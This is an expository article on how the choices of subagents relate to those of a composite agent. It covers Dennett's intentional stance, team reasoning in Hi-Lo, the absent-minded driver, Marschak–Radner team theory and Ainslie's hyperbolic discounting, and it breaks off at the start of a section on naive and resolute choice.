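# How the Decisions of Subagents Relate to the Choices of a Larger Agent

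## What it means for an agent to be made of agents

A company is made up of departments, which are made up of people. The people make choices, the departments have their own aims and budgets, and newspapers write about the company as a single decision-maker that enters a market or cuts its prices. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a published conversation between a researcher in Prague and the language model Claude, starts with this case and goes on to states and their citizens.

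Suppose a company's sales department promises delivery within a week, because sales earn it bonuses, while the production department schedules long runs of one product to keep its costs down. The goods arrive late, although nobody chose that. What does the whole choose, given what its parts choose, and is that the choice of an agent? The same questions arise for a person with competing desires, a court with several judges or a market with its traders. Decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and social choice theory (the study of how groups combine their members' preferences) each supply part of the answer. Agent foundations is a younger line of research that aims to work out mathematically what an agent is.

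### The intentional stance

The definition of "agent" should leave open whether something made of agents can itself be one. Requiring a brain, for example, would rule out companies from the start. Much of this literature takes its definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *True Believers* (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the insides and assumes the thing will work as designed. One can predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the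 world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

Dennett shows the power of this last method with a phone call. A woman asks the caller, who is bringing the boss home to dinner, to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her and ascribes ordinary beliefs and desires to the two speakers can predict that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. An imagined Martian who knows only physics can predict this too, but only by calculating every physical interaction along the road, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away.

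An obvious worry is that the method works on anything. Dennett's own example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but everyone knew that already and picked the beliefs and desires to fit, so the description adds no predictive power. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make the same point mathematically. An agent that values every outcome equally has no reason to prefer one act to another, so any behaviour counts as rational for it, and describing a system as such an agent doesn't help predict what it will do. They call an agent non-trivial only if its rule for acting changes in response to at least some change in how the rest of the system works.

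An agent is anything whose behaviour an observer predicts well by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit emphasises how short such descriptions are, giving the example of "the cat is chasing the mouse", which would take a very long description in physical terms.

Dennett's earlier paper, *Intentional Systems* (1971), held that whether a thing counts as an intentional system depends on the strategies of whoever is trying to predict it. By 1981 he was arguing that this doesn't make agency subjective, because observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a recent mathematical treatment, also treats the stance as optional. It allows that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways,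 which casts doubt on attempts to sort agents from non-agents by behaviour alone. So a company can be described as one agent or as two hundred, and both descriptions can be correct.

### Subagents and components

A subagent is part of a larger agent, and an observer can usefully describe it as having its own beliefs and goals. The larger agent is called a composite agent, though some authors call it a superagent or coalition. Kulveit requires the intentional stance, which means describing something as having beliefs and goals, to be useful for both the subagents and the composite agent.

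A department counts as an agent because attributing beliefs and desires to it helps predict what it will do. A colleague who knows that the department wants to protect its budget, and believes that head office is planning cuts, can guess what it will do with unspent money in December. The department's printer is only a component, because people can already predict everything worth predicting about it from its function, and attributing a desire to print adds nothing.

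*The Society of Mind* (1986), by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, gives the best-known account of a mind made of many small agents, but by this definition they are mostly components. Minsky uses the example of drinking a cup of tea. Grasping agents keep hold of the cup, balancing agents keep the tea from spilling, thirst agents want you to drink, and moving agents bring the cup to your lips. None of them is concerned with the others' work, yet together they get the tea drunk. Minsky insists that no agent may itself be intelligent. If an agent seems to have a complicated job, he replaces it with a society of simpler ones, since otherwise the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. For example, his agent Builder, which stacks a child's blocks, seems from the outside to know how to build towers, but it consists only of switches that turn one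 another on and off.

Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) traces the theory to conversations between Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT in the early 1970s. They had been building a robot to copy block structures, and no single method was enough. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone and also needed to know which objects were likely to be there. Singh compares the simplest agents to subroutines in a computer program, and he warns against picturing a human community, because people are general-purpose and these agents are highly specialised. An abandoned book draft from the mid-1970s described "sub-persons" who warn and censor one another. These were closer to subagents in the present sense, though even there no agent had significant intelligence by itself.

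There is no agreed line between a component and a subagent. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, an informal collection, reports a strict test that the researcher Richard Ngo suggested, in which a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its position in the wider world. A department passes this test and a balancing reflex fails it, while a craving for tea is harder to classify. The notes also describe a looser view, which they associate with Michael Levin, that agency comes in degrees and every agent consists of parts slightly less agent-like than itself.

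Most of the hard cases are inside the head. A sceptic can object that although anyone can model a mind as a group of agents, the model isn't useful, because calling the mind's parts agents predicts nothing that a description of their functions would miss. The same objection applies to calling a lectern an agent. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kulveit for AXRP, was not sure that he accepted the picture of a mind as a group of agents either. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) includes a theorem that gives the objection some support, although the paper uses it constructively. For agents represented as probability distributions, one can split a given agent into as many different subagents as one likes, with a weighted combination that gives back the original. If agents are that easy to decompose, finding a decomposition is poor evidence that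 the parts are really there.

Kulveit replies by pointing to conflict between the parts. He wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but he also wants to drink good tea and spend time with his partner. One desire could take over and suppress the rest, or each could do better as part of the whole. Describing him as one agent with one fixed set of goals leaves out which of these is happening and how the goals change, as when an adult discards childhood preferences that now look foolish. He argues that a mathematical theory of parts and wholes would let people specify which such changes are acceptable, in a person or in an AI system that has learned conflicting goals. Kulveit acknowledges that this theory doesn't exist yet, so his argument is more a promise of useful work than an example of it. The sceptic's point about minds stands until someone shows a prediction that the one-agent description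 misses, but it is much weaker for companies, because their parts are people.

### Telling a composite agent from a crowd

With a company, the doubt is about whether the whole is an agent. Claude proposed the test cases in Kulveit's dialogue, and Kulveit accepted them. An ant colony probably qualifies as an agent, because the goals of surviving, growing and protecting the queen may predict what it does better than a record of which ant met which. The individual ants also qualify, but only just, since Dennett allows that the intentional stance works on insects. The colony has no single correct description, though. The essay *a phylogeny of agents* points out that the boundaries an observer draws and the goals they ascribe determine what kind of agency they find.

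A random crowd in a shopping mall is not an agent, although every shopper is. The shoppers' separate errands and the physics of crowded corridors predict how the crowd moves, and ascribing a goal to the crowd would not improve the prediction. A corporation clearly is an agent, because its strategy and its beliefs about the market are often the best guide to what it will do next. Its ultimate goal is less clear. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too poorly to share complex values, so they settle on the simplest one, survival. The conjecture rests on a rough argument and a few anecdotes.

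Kulveit has also used the example of a university's tea appreciation society. Its members are fully agents. The society is a composite agent, but a weak one, because knowing that it wants to hold tastings lets an observer predict little more than a room booking. Calling an agent "higher" in such a hierarchy means only that it contains the others, not that it is more powerful.

A composite agent can have a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of actor-critic algorithms, which are learning programs with two parts. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither aims at the reward itself, but for a one-step version, they prove that a coarser model with a single reward-maximising agent faithfully represents the pair. They also prove that, under certain conditions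 on how the coarser model relates to the more detailed one, parts that never adjust to changes elsewhere in the system cannot form a non-trivial agent.

### Some terms from decision theory and game theory

A *utility* is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An *expected utility maximiser* always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Say the sales department can go to a trade fair that brings 100 orders or none, with even chances, or stay at home and collect 40 certain orders. If its utility is the number of orders, the fair has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, more than the 40 from staying at home. If its utilities are instead 10 for 100 orders, 7 for 40 and 0 for none, the fair has an expected utility of 5, less than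 the 7 from staying at home.

A *dominated strategy* is a course of action that does worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another it could have taken. Suppose a purchasing department pays one euro to switch from supplier A to supplier B, another to switch from B to C, and a third to switch back to A. It ends up with its original supplier and three euros less than if it had never switched.

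A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. If two departments swap offices and each prefers its new one, the swap is a Pareto improvement. Moving money from one department's budget to the other's usually isn't, even if the money does a lot of good.

In a *Nash equilibrium* no party can do better by changing only its own choice, but the result isn't necessarily good. Suppose two departments share a customer database. Each time a department tidies it, that department loses 3 and both departments gain 2. Tidying therefore leaves a department 1 worse off, whatever the other does, so neither tidies and both get 0. If both tidied, each would get 4 − 3 = 1. Each department has chosen rationally, but if the company's preferences include both departments' interests, the company has followed a dominated strategy.

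Head office might try to fix this by asking the departments what a clean database is worth to them, but departments can exaggerate. A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if each participant does best by reporting truthfully. Dividing a budget in proportion to stated needs is not incentive-compatible, because a department gets more money by inflating its claim. An auction for a meeting room is incentive-compatible if the highest bidder gets the room and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a department values the room at 10. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then the department pays more than the room is worth to it. Bidding 8 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 8 and 10, and then the department loses a room it could have had for less than 10.

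A reader's comment on Kulveit's dialogue gives a small example of two agents that do not together form a third. Two players each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and both choose to flip. Each may have a good reason, since a player who expects the opponent to outguess any definite choice does best by flipping. But the pair then produces each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, and no utility function over the combinations makes that the single best joint choice, because some definite combination always does at least as well. If both had chosen heads, the pair could be described as an agent that wants two heads.

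Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well a group can be modeled as a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and are harmed by the world total. The researchers weakened the citizens' preference for pollution by varying amounts and computed the Nash equilibrium among all the citizens. They then checked how well a model with only five players, one per country, predicted that equilibrium, compared with a forecast that nothing would change.

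| Voting rule | Error of the five-player model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (voters pay for the loss their votes cause others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median (the middle proposal wins) | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Treating a country as one agent helps under the first two rules but not under the third. The comparison slightly favours the first rule, which is incentive-compatible, because the model assumes that the intervention leaves part of each country's utility unchanged, and the researchers knew this to be true only under that rule. The failure under the third rule, the random dictator, may also be partly due to the difficulty of fitting the model to a lottery.

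### Two directions

The voting countries are an example of one of the two large problems in this subject, which is whether any rule can turn members' given preferences into preferences that a single agent could have. Social choice theory studies this problem, and in the AXRP interview Kulveit complains that it covers only how members influence the group. The group also influences its members. A corporation may want its employees to be more loyal, and a cult can shape its members until they approve of whatever the cult needs, so asking them whether they are content reveals very little.

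The other problem is how the separate choices of existing parts can add up to a coordinated whole. It arises even when nobody disagrees. Two departments may both want an important customer to get a call that afternoon, but if each assumes the other has made it, neither will call.

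## Parts that share a goal but choose separately

The simplest case in which parts with a shared goal can fail to act together is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating, and they receive these payoffs:

| | Second player: High | Second player: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: High** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **First player: Low** | 0 each | 1 each |

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, report that the overwhelming majority of people choose High in experiments with this game, even when the experimenters give the two choices neutral names. Explaining why High is the rational choice is much harder than choosing it.

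In standard game theory, when all the players receive the same payoff, the best joint plan is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by switching while the others keep to the plan. A switch that helped one player would help them all, so the new plan would be better than the best one, which is impossible.

But a worse plan can be an equilibrium too. If both players choose Low, each gets 1, and a player who switches alone gets 0. *Team Reasoning*, an overview of theory and evidence, mentions a third equilibrium in a note. In it, each player chooses High with probability 1/3. High then gives the other player an expected 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and Low gives 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, so neither can gain by changing alone, although both would do better if they both chose Low.

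Suppose the first player tries to reason her way to High. High is best for her if the second player will choose High, so she asks what he will do. He is rational, so he will choose High if he expects her to. Whether he expects that depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. This argument gives her no reason to prefer High, because it works equally well with "Low" in place of "High" throughout. If she assumed that he was equally likely to choose either, High would give her 1 on average and Low 0.5. But she can't derive that probability from the assumption that both players are rational.

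Making people care about each other doesn't remove the difficulty. Gold and Sugden use the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the type of game that the two departments with the untidy database were playing. Both players get 8 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Suppose that each player stops caring about their own payoff and cares only about the average of the two. The average is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect, and 5 if only one defects. The game is now a version of Hi-Lo. Both players have the same goal, but joint defection is still an equilibrium because a player who switches alone lowers the average from 6 to 5.

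With other payoffs, a shared goal is enough to get both departments to tidy the database. A department that tidies alone raises the average payoff from 0 to 0.5, so if both cared about the average, each would tidy regardless of what the other did.

### Team reasoning

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden, Natalie Gold and others think the standard theory fails at Hi-Lo because its players ask the wrong question. Each player asks "What should I do?", and the answer depends on the other player. If they asked "What should we do?", the answer would obviously be that both should choose High. In *team reasoning*, each member works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does their own share of it. Gold and Sugden write this out as an argument with four premises:

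1. I am a member of the group.
2. Every member regards the group as a single agent.
3. Every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. One particular combination of actions gives the group a higher payoff than any other.

The last three must also be common knowledge, which means that every member knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. The conclusion is "I should do my part of that combination," which in Hi-Lo means choosing High. The player can reach this conclusion without first predicting the other's choice, unlike in the earlier endless reasoning, which only gave "High, if I expect you to choose High."

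The same argument implies that players should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a conclusion many game theorists reject. Ken Binmore argues that defection is better for a player whatever the opponent does, so anyone who rationally cooperates must have different payoffs from the ones in the table. Gold and Sugden reply that the table gives each player's payoffs when acting as an individual. A player who sees the problem as one "for us" is choosing on behalf of a different agent, with its own payoffs. This answers Binmore only if people can change which agent they are choosing for. The case that they can is stronger in Hi-Lo, where changing the payoffs alone has not explained what people do.

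The second premise looks suspicious because it assumes that people already see themselves as one agent, when team reasoning is supposed to explain how separate people come to act as one. Gold and Sugden point out that ordinary decision theory starts in the same way. In a group with only one member, the second premise becomes "I regard myself as an agent", and the argument becomes ordinary individual choice. Anyone who reasons from goals to actions has to begin with some idea of whose goals and actions they are. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it doesn't explain how people come to see themselves as a group.

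Bacharach's answer is psychological. He compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. A player who notices that both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect may start to think in terms of "we", while one who notices the chance of being double-crossed may not. Nobody chooses to think as "we" in order to solve the problem, although one person can prompt it in another, for example by asking "Would you like to dance?" The philosopher Margaret Gilbert treats the same question as the start of an exchange of commitments, which oblige the two people to act together.

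Bacharach also allows for uncertainty about how the other player sees the game. In the example with payoffs of 8, 6 and 5, suppose each player thinks as part of the group with probability w and otherwise defects. If everyone who thinks as part of the group cooperates, the average payoff is 8w² + 5 × 2w(1 − w) + 6(1 − w)², which simplifies to 6 + 2w(2w − 1). If they all defect, it is 6. So cooperation is better for the group only if w is more than one half. Bacharach thought that differences in how people see the game could explain why some cooperate and others defect in experiments. Gold and Sugden put the usual share of cooperators at 40 to 50 per cent when strangers play once for money.

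Sugden wants a stronger guarantee. In his version, members do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others reason in the same way and will do theirs. This rule seems circular because it refers to itself. Gold and Sugden compare it to an international treaty that a country can ratify now but that binds it only once enough countries have ratified. The comparison shows that the rule makes sense. But a country still has to decide whether to ratify, and Gold and Sugden accept that each person must likewise decide whether to adopt team reasoning.

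The two versions can lead to different choices. For example, one department may think of the company as "we" and be almost certain that the other doesn't. On Bacharach's account, it should tidy the database anyway, because one tidy department is better for the pair than none. On Sugden's account, it has no such reason to tidy, because it has no assurance that the other will do its share.

Hi-Lo is a poor test of whether people actually reason as a team, because many theories predict that players will choose High. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory, which holds that people coordinate by relying on shared beliefs about which option others are drawn to before they start to reason. Suppose two strangers each have to name one of Nice, Capri, Ibiza and Dortmund, and win a prize if they match. A player who asks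 where most people would like to go will pick one of the resorts. A team reasoner might pick Dortmund, because "pick the odd one out" is a rule both players could follow. One of the paper's two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so neither theory accounts for both results.

*Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) tested team reasoning against an even simpler theory, in which players choose as if the other player were picking at random. Both theories predict High in Hi-Lo, so testing them requires a game in which their predictions differ. Suppose each player chooses A, B or C. Both get 3 if they both choose A, 2 if they both choose B, 2 if one chooses B and the other C, and nothing otherwise. Against a random opponent, A yields an average of 3/3 = 1 and B yields (2 + 2)/3 = 4/3, so the simpler theory predicts B, while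 team reasoning predicts A.

### The absent-minded driver

One person who acts at different times, and forgets in between, can face the same problem as a group. Game theorists say a decision-maker has *imperfect recall* when he loses information he had earlier. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known example. A man in a bar is planning his late-night drive home along a highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, an outcome worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to sleep in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

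Any plan he makes must therefore treat the two exits alike. If he plans to leave, he will do so at the first exit and get 0, whereas continuing past both gets him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either, since he intended to drive past both. Leaving now would get him 0 or 4, an average of 2, and continuing would get him 1. So he wants to leave, although he hasn't learned anything (he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit) and his preferences haven't changed. But if he is a driver who leaves at exits, he must be at the first one, because he would never have reached the second, so he should continue.

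He can do better by choosing at random. Suppose that at each exit he continues with probability p. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, which gives the highest expected payoff, 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25, which is also more than he would get from either plan without chance.

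He still wants to change his mind when he reaches an exit. In nine such journeys that go exactly according to the probabilities, he reaches the first exit nine times and the second six times, so 9 of the 15 exits he reaches are first exits. He should therefore believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. If he could now reset p for this exit and any later one, he would lower it from 2/3 to 1/3, and his expected payoff, as he now sees it, would rise from 1.6 to 1.8. Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that the best plan conflicts with what he wants when he has to carry it out.

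Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. A driver at one exit controls only what he does there, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. He is at the first exit with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Leaving pays 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so it is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he reaches home with probability 1/3 and the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. Continuing from the second exit pays 1. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

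Continuing and leaving tie because p is the best he could have chosen in the bar. Continuing instead of leaving gains him 2 at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second. At the best p, the expected gain, 0.6 × 2, equals the expected loss, 0.4 × 3. If one were larger, he could have made a better plan by continuing slightly more or less often.

It still seems odd that the driver values the trip at 1.6 at an exit but only 4/3 in the bar. In a companion paper, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry observed that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives. In the bar the driver averages over journeys, but at an exit he averages over exits reached, so a journey that gets past the first exit counts twice.

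Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), asking why the driver should treat a change of mind now as no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. If he assumes that whatever probability he chooses will apply at this exit and any later one, the only plan he will not want to revise is to leave with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 1.33 from the best plan. They also thought the puzzle was strongest when the driver cannot choose at random. Aumann and colleagues' method then produces no stable plan, because a driver who always continues wants to leave, and one who always leaves must be at the first exit, where continuing would get him home.

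Which view is right depends on whether the same agent decides at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein mention that J. R. Isbell, in 1957, treated the forgetful decision-maker as an organisation of many agents with the same interests, who act at different points and follow simple instructions. If two employees stand at the two exits and neither knows which exit is theirs, each controls only one decision, and Aumann and colleagues' assumption is correct. The assumption is much less obvious for a single driver who will reason in the same way at both exits.

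Treating the driver as two people also allows a plan that he can't use. Itzhak Gilboa described the problem as a game between two agents who are equally likely to act first. If one always leaves and the other always continues, they get home half the time and their expected payoff is 2. The driver can't follow this plan because he can't tell which of the two agents he is supposed to be.

If each choice is taken separately, the best plan is stable in all problems of this kind, but the proof assumes that situations the driver can't tell apart fall into separate groups. This means that if at the first exit he thinks he might be at the second, then at the second he also thinks he might be at the first. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops this assumption and gives a case in which the best plan is not stable. It also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with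 less.

A stable plan can also be a bad one, as in Hi-Lo. Suppose a forgetful traveller must turn left or right at each of two identical junctions. Two left turns are worth 2, two right turns are worth 1, and one of each is worth nothing. If she turns left with probability q, her expected payoff is 2q² + (1 − q)². Always turning left is best, but always turning right is also stable, because changing only one turn would reduce her payoff from 1 to 0. Turning left with probability 1/3 is stable too, with an expected payoff of 2/3. These three plans correspond to the three equilibria of Hi-Lo, with her choices at the two junctions in place of the two players' choices.

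Her payoff, like the driver's, is a polynomial (a sum of powers of q). In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) used this connection to study how hard it is to find good plans in much larger problems. The best plan is the highest point of a polynomial, while a plan that is stable in Aumann and colleagues' sense is a point from which no small change brings an immediate gain. Finding the highest point is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it quickly for every large problem. Finding a stable point is probably easier, though nobody knows a fast method that always works for that either. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the analysis to games with several forgetful players. A single forgetful agent always has a best plan, but Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) point out that games with several such players may have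 no equilibrium if the players randomise separately at each decision.

### Parts that know different things

In most organisations the parts also have different information. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this situation in their theory of teams. They define a team as a group whose members share a goal but each have their own information and make their own decisions. The members can agree beforehand on a rule for how each of them will act given what that member sees. The problem is to find the best combination of rules.

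Suppose two departments of a company share a van. Each morning, each department has an urgent parcel with probability 0.6, independently of the other, and must decide whether to send for the van without knowing whether the other has a parcel. A parcel delivered on time is worth 1 to the company, but if both departments send for the van, neither parcel arrives on time. The natural rule is for each department to send for the van whenever it has an urgent parcel. This works only when exactly one of them has a parcel, so it is worth 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 a day on average. The company would do better if one department never used the van, since the other could then get its parcels delivered on time on 60 per cent of days, for an average of 0.6 a day. An outsider who watched only the department that never sends for the van might think it didn't care about its customers.

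If the departments could telephone each other, they would deliver a parcel whenever there was at least one, for an average of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 parcels a day. So a daily phone call is worth up to 0.24 of a parcel to the company. Without one, they have to settle in advance which department will give up the van. Team reasoning can't settle this, because two combinations of rules are equally good and the fourth premise requires one that is better than all the others. Gold and Sugden leave open what team reasoners should do in such cases.

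Sometimes a very short message is enough. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, one officer can see the battlefield and another commands the artillery but can't see anything. The first may be unable to describe the enemy's position, but he can still tell the second whether to fire.

The van problem has only four combinations of rules, few enough to compare by hand. The number grows quickly when the members act more than once. Suppose two agents each see one of two signals at every step and then take one of two actions. A complete rule specifies an action after every possible sequence of signals. Over three steps there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences, so each agent has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible rules. Together they have about 268 million combinations, and adding a fourth step raises that to more than a billion billion.

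*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that there is no fast general method for finding the best rules for a team of agents who share a single reward but each make their own observations. The world they observe changes partly by chance and partly because of what they all do. The problem is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. This means it is among the hardest problems for which the time needed to check a proposed solution may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For NP-hard problems, computer scientists only suspect that no fast general method exists.

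The difficulty comes from dividing up the information. A single agent who receives all the observations can plan backwards from the last step, choosing the best action at each step given everything seen so far. Two separate agents can't do this, because the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the first never receives. They could take turns improving their rules, with each agent changing its rule while the other's stays fixed. The shared payoff would never fall, but they could get stuck at the equivalent of both players choosing Low.

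Still, the proof concerns the hardest cases, and many teams have easier problems. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies several types of these, including some in which no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe. A computer can quickly find the best rules for some teams of this kind that are trying to reach a definite goal.

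## Parts whose goals conflict

The absent-minded driver's goal stayed the same, but he lost track of where he was. More often, people remember a plan but no longer want to carry it out when the time comes. For example, a man resolves on Monday to stay sober on Saturday, but on Saturday he would rather drink. An observer can predict both choices by ascribing one set of goals to the Monday self and another to the Saturday self. On this description, a person is a composite agent whose subagents take turns deciding and have conflicting goals.

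### How a preference reverses

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. If two rewards are a fixed time apart, postponing both then shrinks their values equally, so a person never changes her mind about which is better. The economist Robert Strotz pointed out in 1956 that any other pattern of discounting makes preferences inconsistent over time. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that people and animals follow one particular pattern, hyperbolic discounting. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, gives its most common formula:

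V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay, k measures impatience, and V is the reward's value now.

Let k be 1 per day, and suppose someone can have 50 now or 100 in a day and a half. The smaller reward is worth 50 to her and the larger is worth 100/2.5 = 40, so she takes the smaller. Ten days earlier she would have preferred the larger, because the smaller was then worth 50/11 ≈ 4.5 and the larger 100/12.5 = 8.0. Her preference flips half a day before the smaller reward is due, when both are worth 33.3.

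Experimenters have found such reversals in both people and pigeons. Many economists explain them with a different formula, David Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is easier to work with. It discounts exponentially but also cuts the value of everything that isn't immediate by a fixed fraction. Some of them add that immediate rewards arouse appetite or emotion. Ainslie cites a finding that this view does not easily explain, because even the earlier reward was at least a year away. Many people who preferred $50 after one year to $100 after three no longer favoured the $50 when both payments were delayed by three more years.

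### Bargaining among successive selves

If the choice between 50 and 100 comes up every ten days and she decides each case separately, she will take the smaller reward every time. Bundling the choices, so that she gets either all the smaller rewards or all the larger ones, can change her decision. In a series of seven, the smaller rewards are worth 61.6 to her now and the larger ones 61.4, so she still takes the 50. With an eighth choice the totals are 62.3 and 62.8, and she waits. The smaller reward is worth 10 more to her in the first pair, but the larger one is worth slightly more in each later pair. Under exponential discounting, bundling would change nothing, because every pair would favour the same reward in the same proportion.

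Ainslie thinks willpower works by creating such bundles. But nothing forces her to treat the choices as a bundle, and she can always take the 50 today and plan to be patient from next time on. With eight choices, this is how the possibilities look to her today:

| Today | The next seven times | Value now |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Larger | 72.8 |
| Larger | Larger | 62.8 |
| Smaller | Smaller | 62.3 |
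| Larger | Smaller | 52.3 |

Taking the smaller reward today is worth 10 more to her than waiting, whatever her later selves do. If the choice keeps recurring, every later self will be in the same position. They are in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. If they all reason this way, they take the smaller reward every time, although each would rather they all waited.

According to Ainslie, the bundle holds together because she doesn't know what her later selves will do, and her choice today is evidence about it. If she gives in, she will expect to give in again, and a self that expects its successors to give in has little reason to hold out. In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players may cooperate because they fear retaliation. A later self can't punish an earlier one, but it can lose confidence in the plan. A recovering alcoholic refuses a single drink because taking it would make it harder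 for her to believe she will stay sober in the future, and without that prospect she has much less reason to stay sober tonight.

Ainslie supports this with a thought experiment he published with John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that whatever she does now, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow. Resisting seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, one cigarette seems harmless. So she has a reason to resist only if her future smoking is still in doubt. Since today's cigarette doesn't physically cause the later ones in this story, it must matter as a precedent. The two sides in the dispute over the absent-minded driver also disagreed about whether a choice should count as evidence about one's other choices.

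The evidence has to be strong. In the series of eight, the later larger rewards are together worth 10.5 more to her now than the later smaller ones, and waiting today is worth 10 less to her than giving in. So waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that she will be patient at all seven later choices by about 95 percentage points, compared with giving in. In a series of twenty, 66 points would be enough.

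An excuse can break the bundle. The alcoholic may reason that drinking on New Year's Eve doesn't predict whether she will drink during the rest of the year, and then reason the same way about her birthday and about Saturdays. Ainslie thinks a rule is easier to keep if there is a bright line between following it and breaking it, as there is between some drinking and none. Dieters have no such line, because they have to eat something. Ainslie reports that most smokers and about half of alcoholics manage to quit for good, but that only five per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off long term. These figures fit his theory, though food and tobacco differ in many other ways that could explain them.

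Experiments support bundling more directly than they support bargaining. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a series of five choices between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. Far more students chose the larger sums when they had to decide all five cases at once than when they decided each separately. The same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and Monterosso found that rats rewarded with sugar water were also more patient when one choice settled the next three trials. But the experimenters tied these choices together, whereas in Ainslie's theory a person has to do it herself.

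A third group of Kirby and Guastello's students comes closer to testing that. These students chose separately, but the experimenters told them their present choice was the best indication of their later ones. They were more patient than students who chose separately without being told this, and less patient than those who chose all at once. Ainslie would expect this result, although the students may also have taken the remark as a hint about what they were supposed to do. In a later study by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, the same kind of suggestion made smokers more patient but had no further effect on non-smokers. Ainslie suggests the non-smokers may already have been controlling their impulses.

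### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Someone who expects to change her mind has alternatives to bargaining with her later selves. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito compares these alternatives using an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A man is thinking about trying an addictive drug. He would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. His second choice is never to take it, and his last is to become an addict. But if he starts, he will become addicted and will then prefer to keep taking it.

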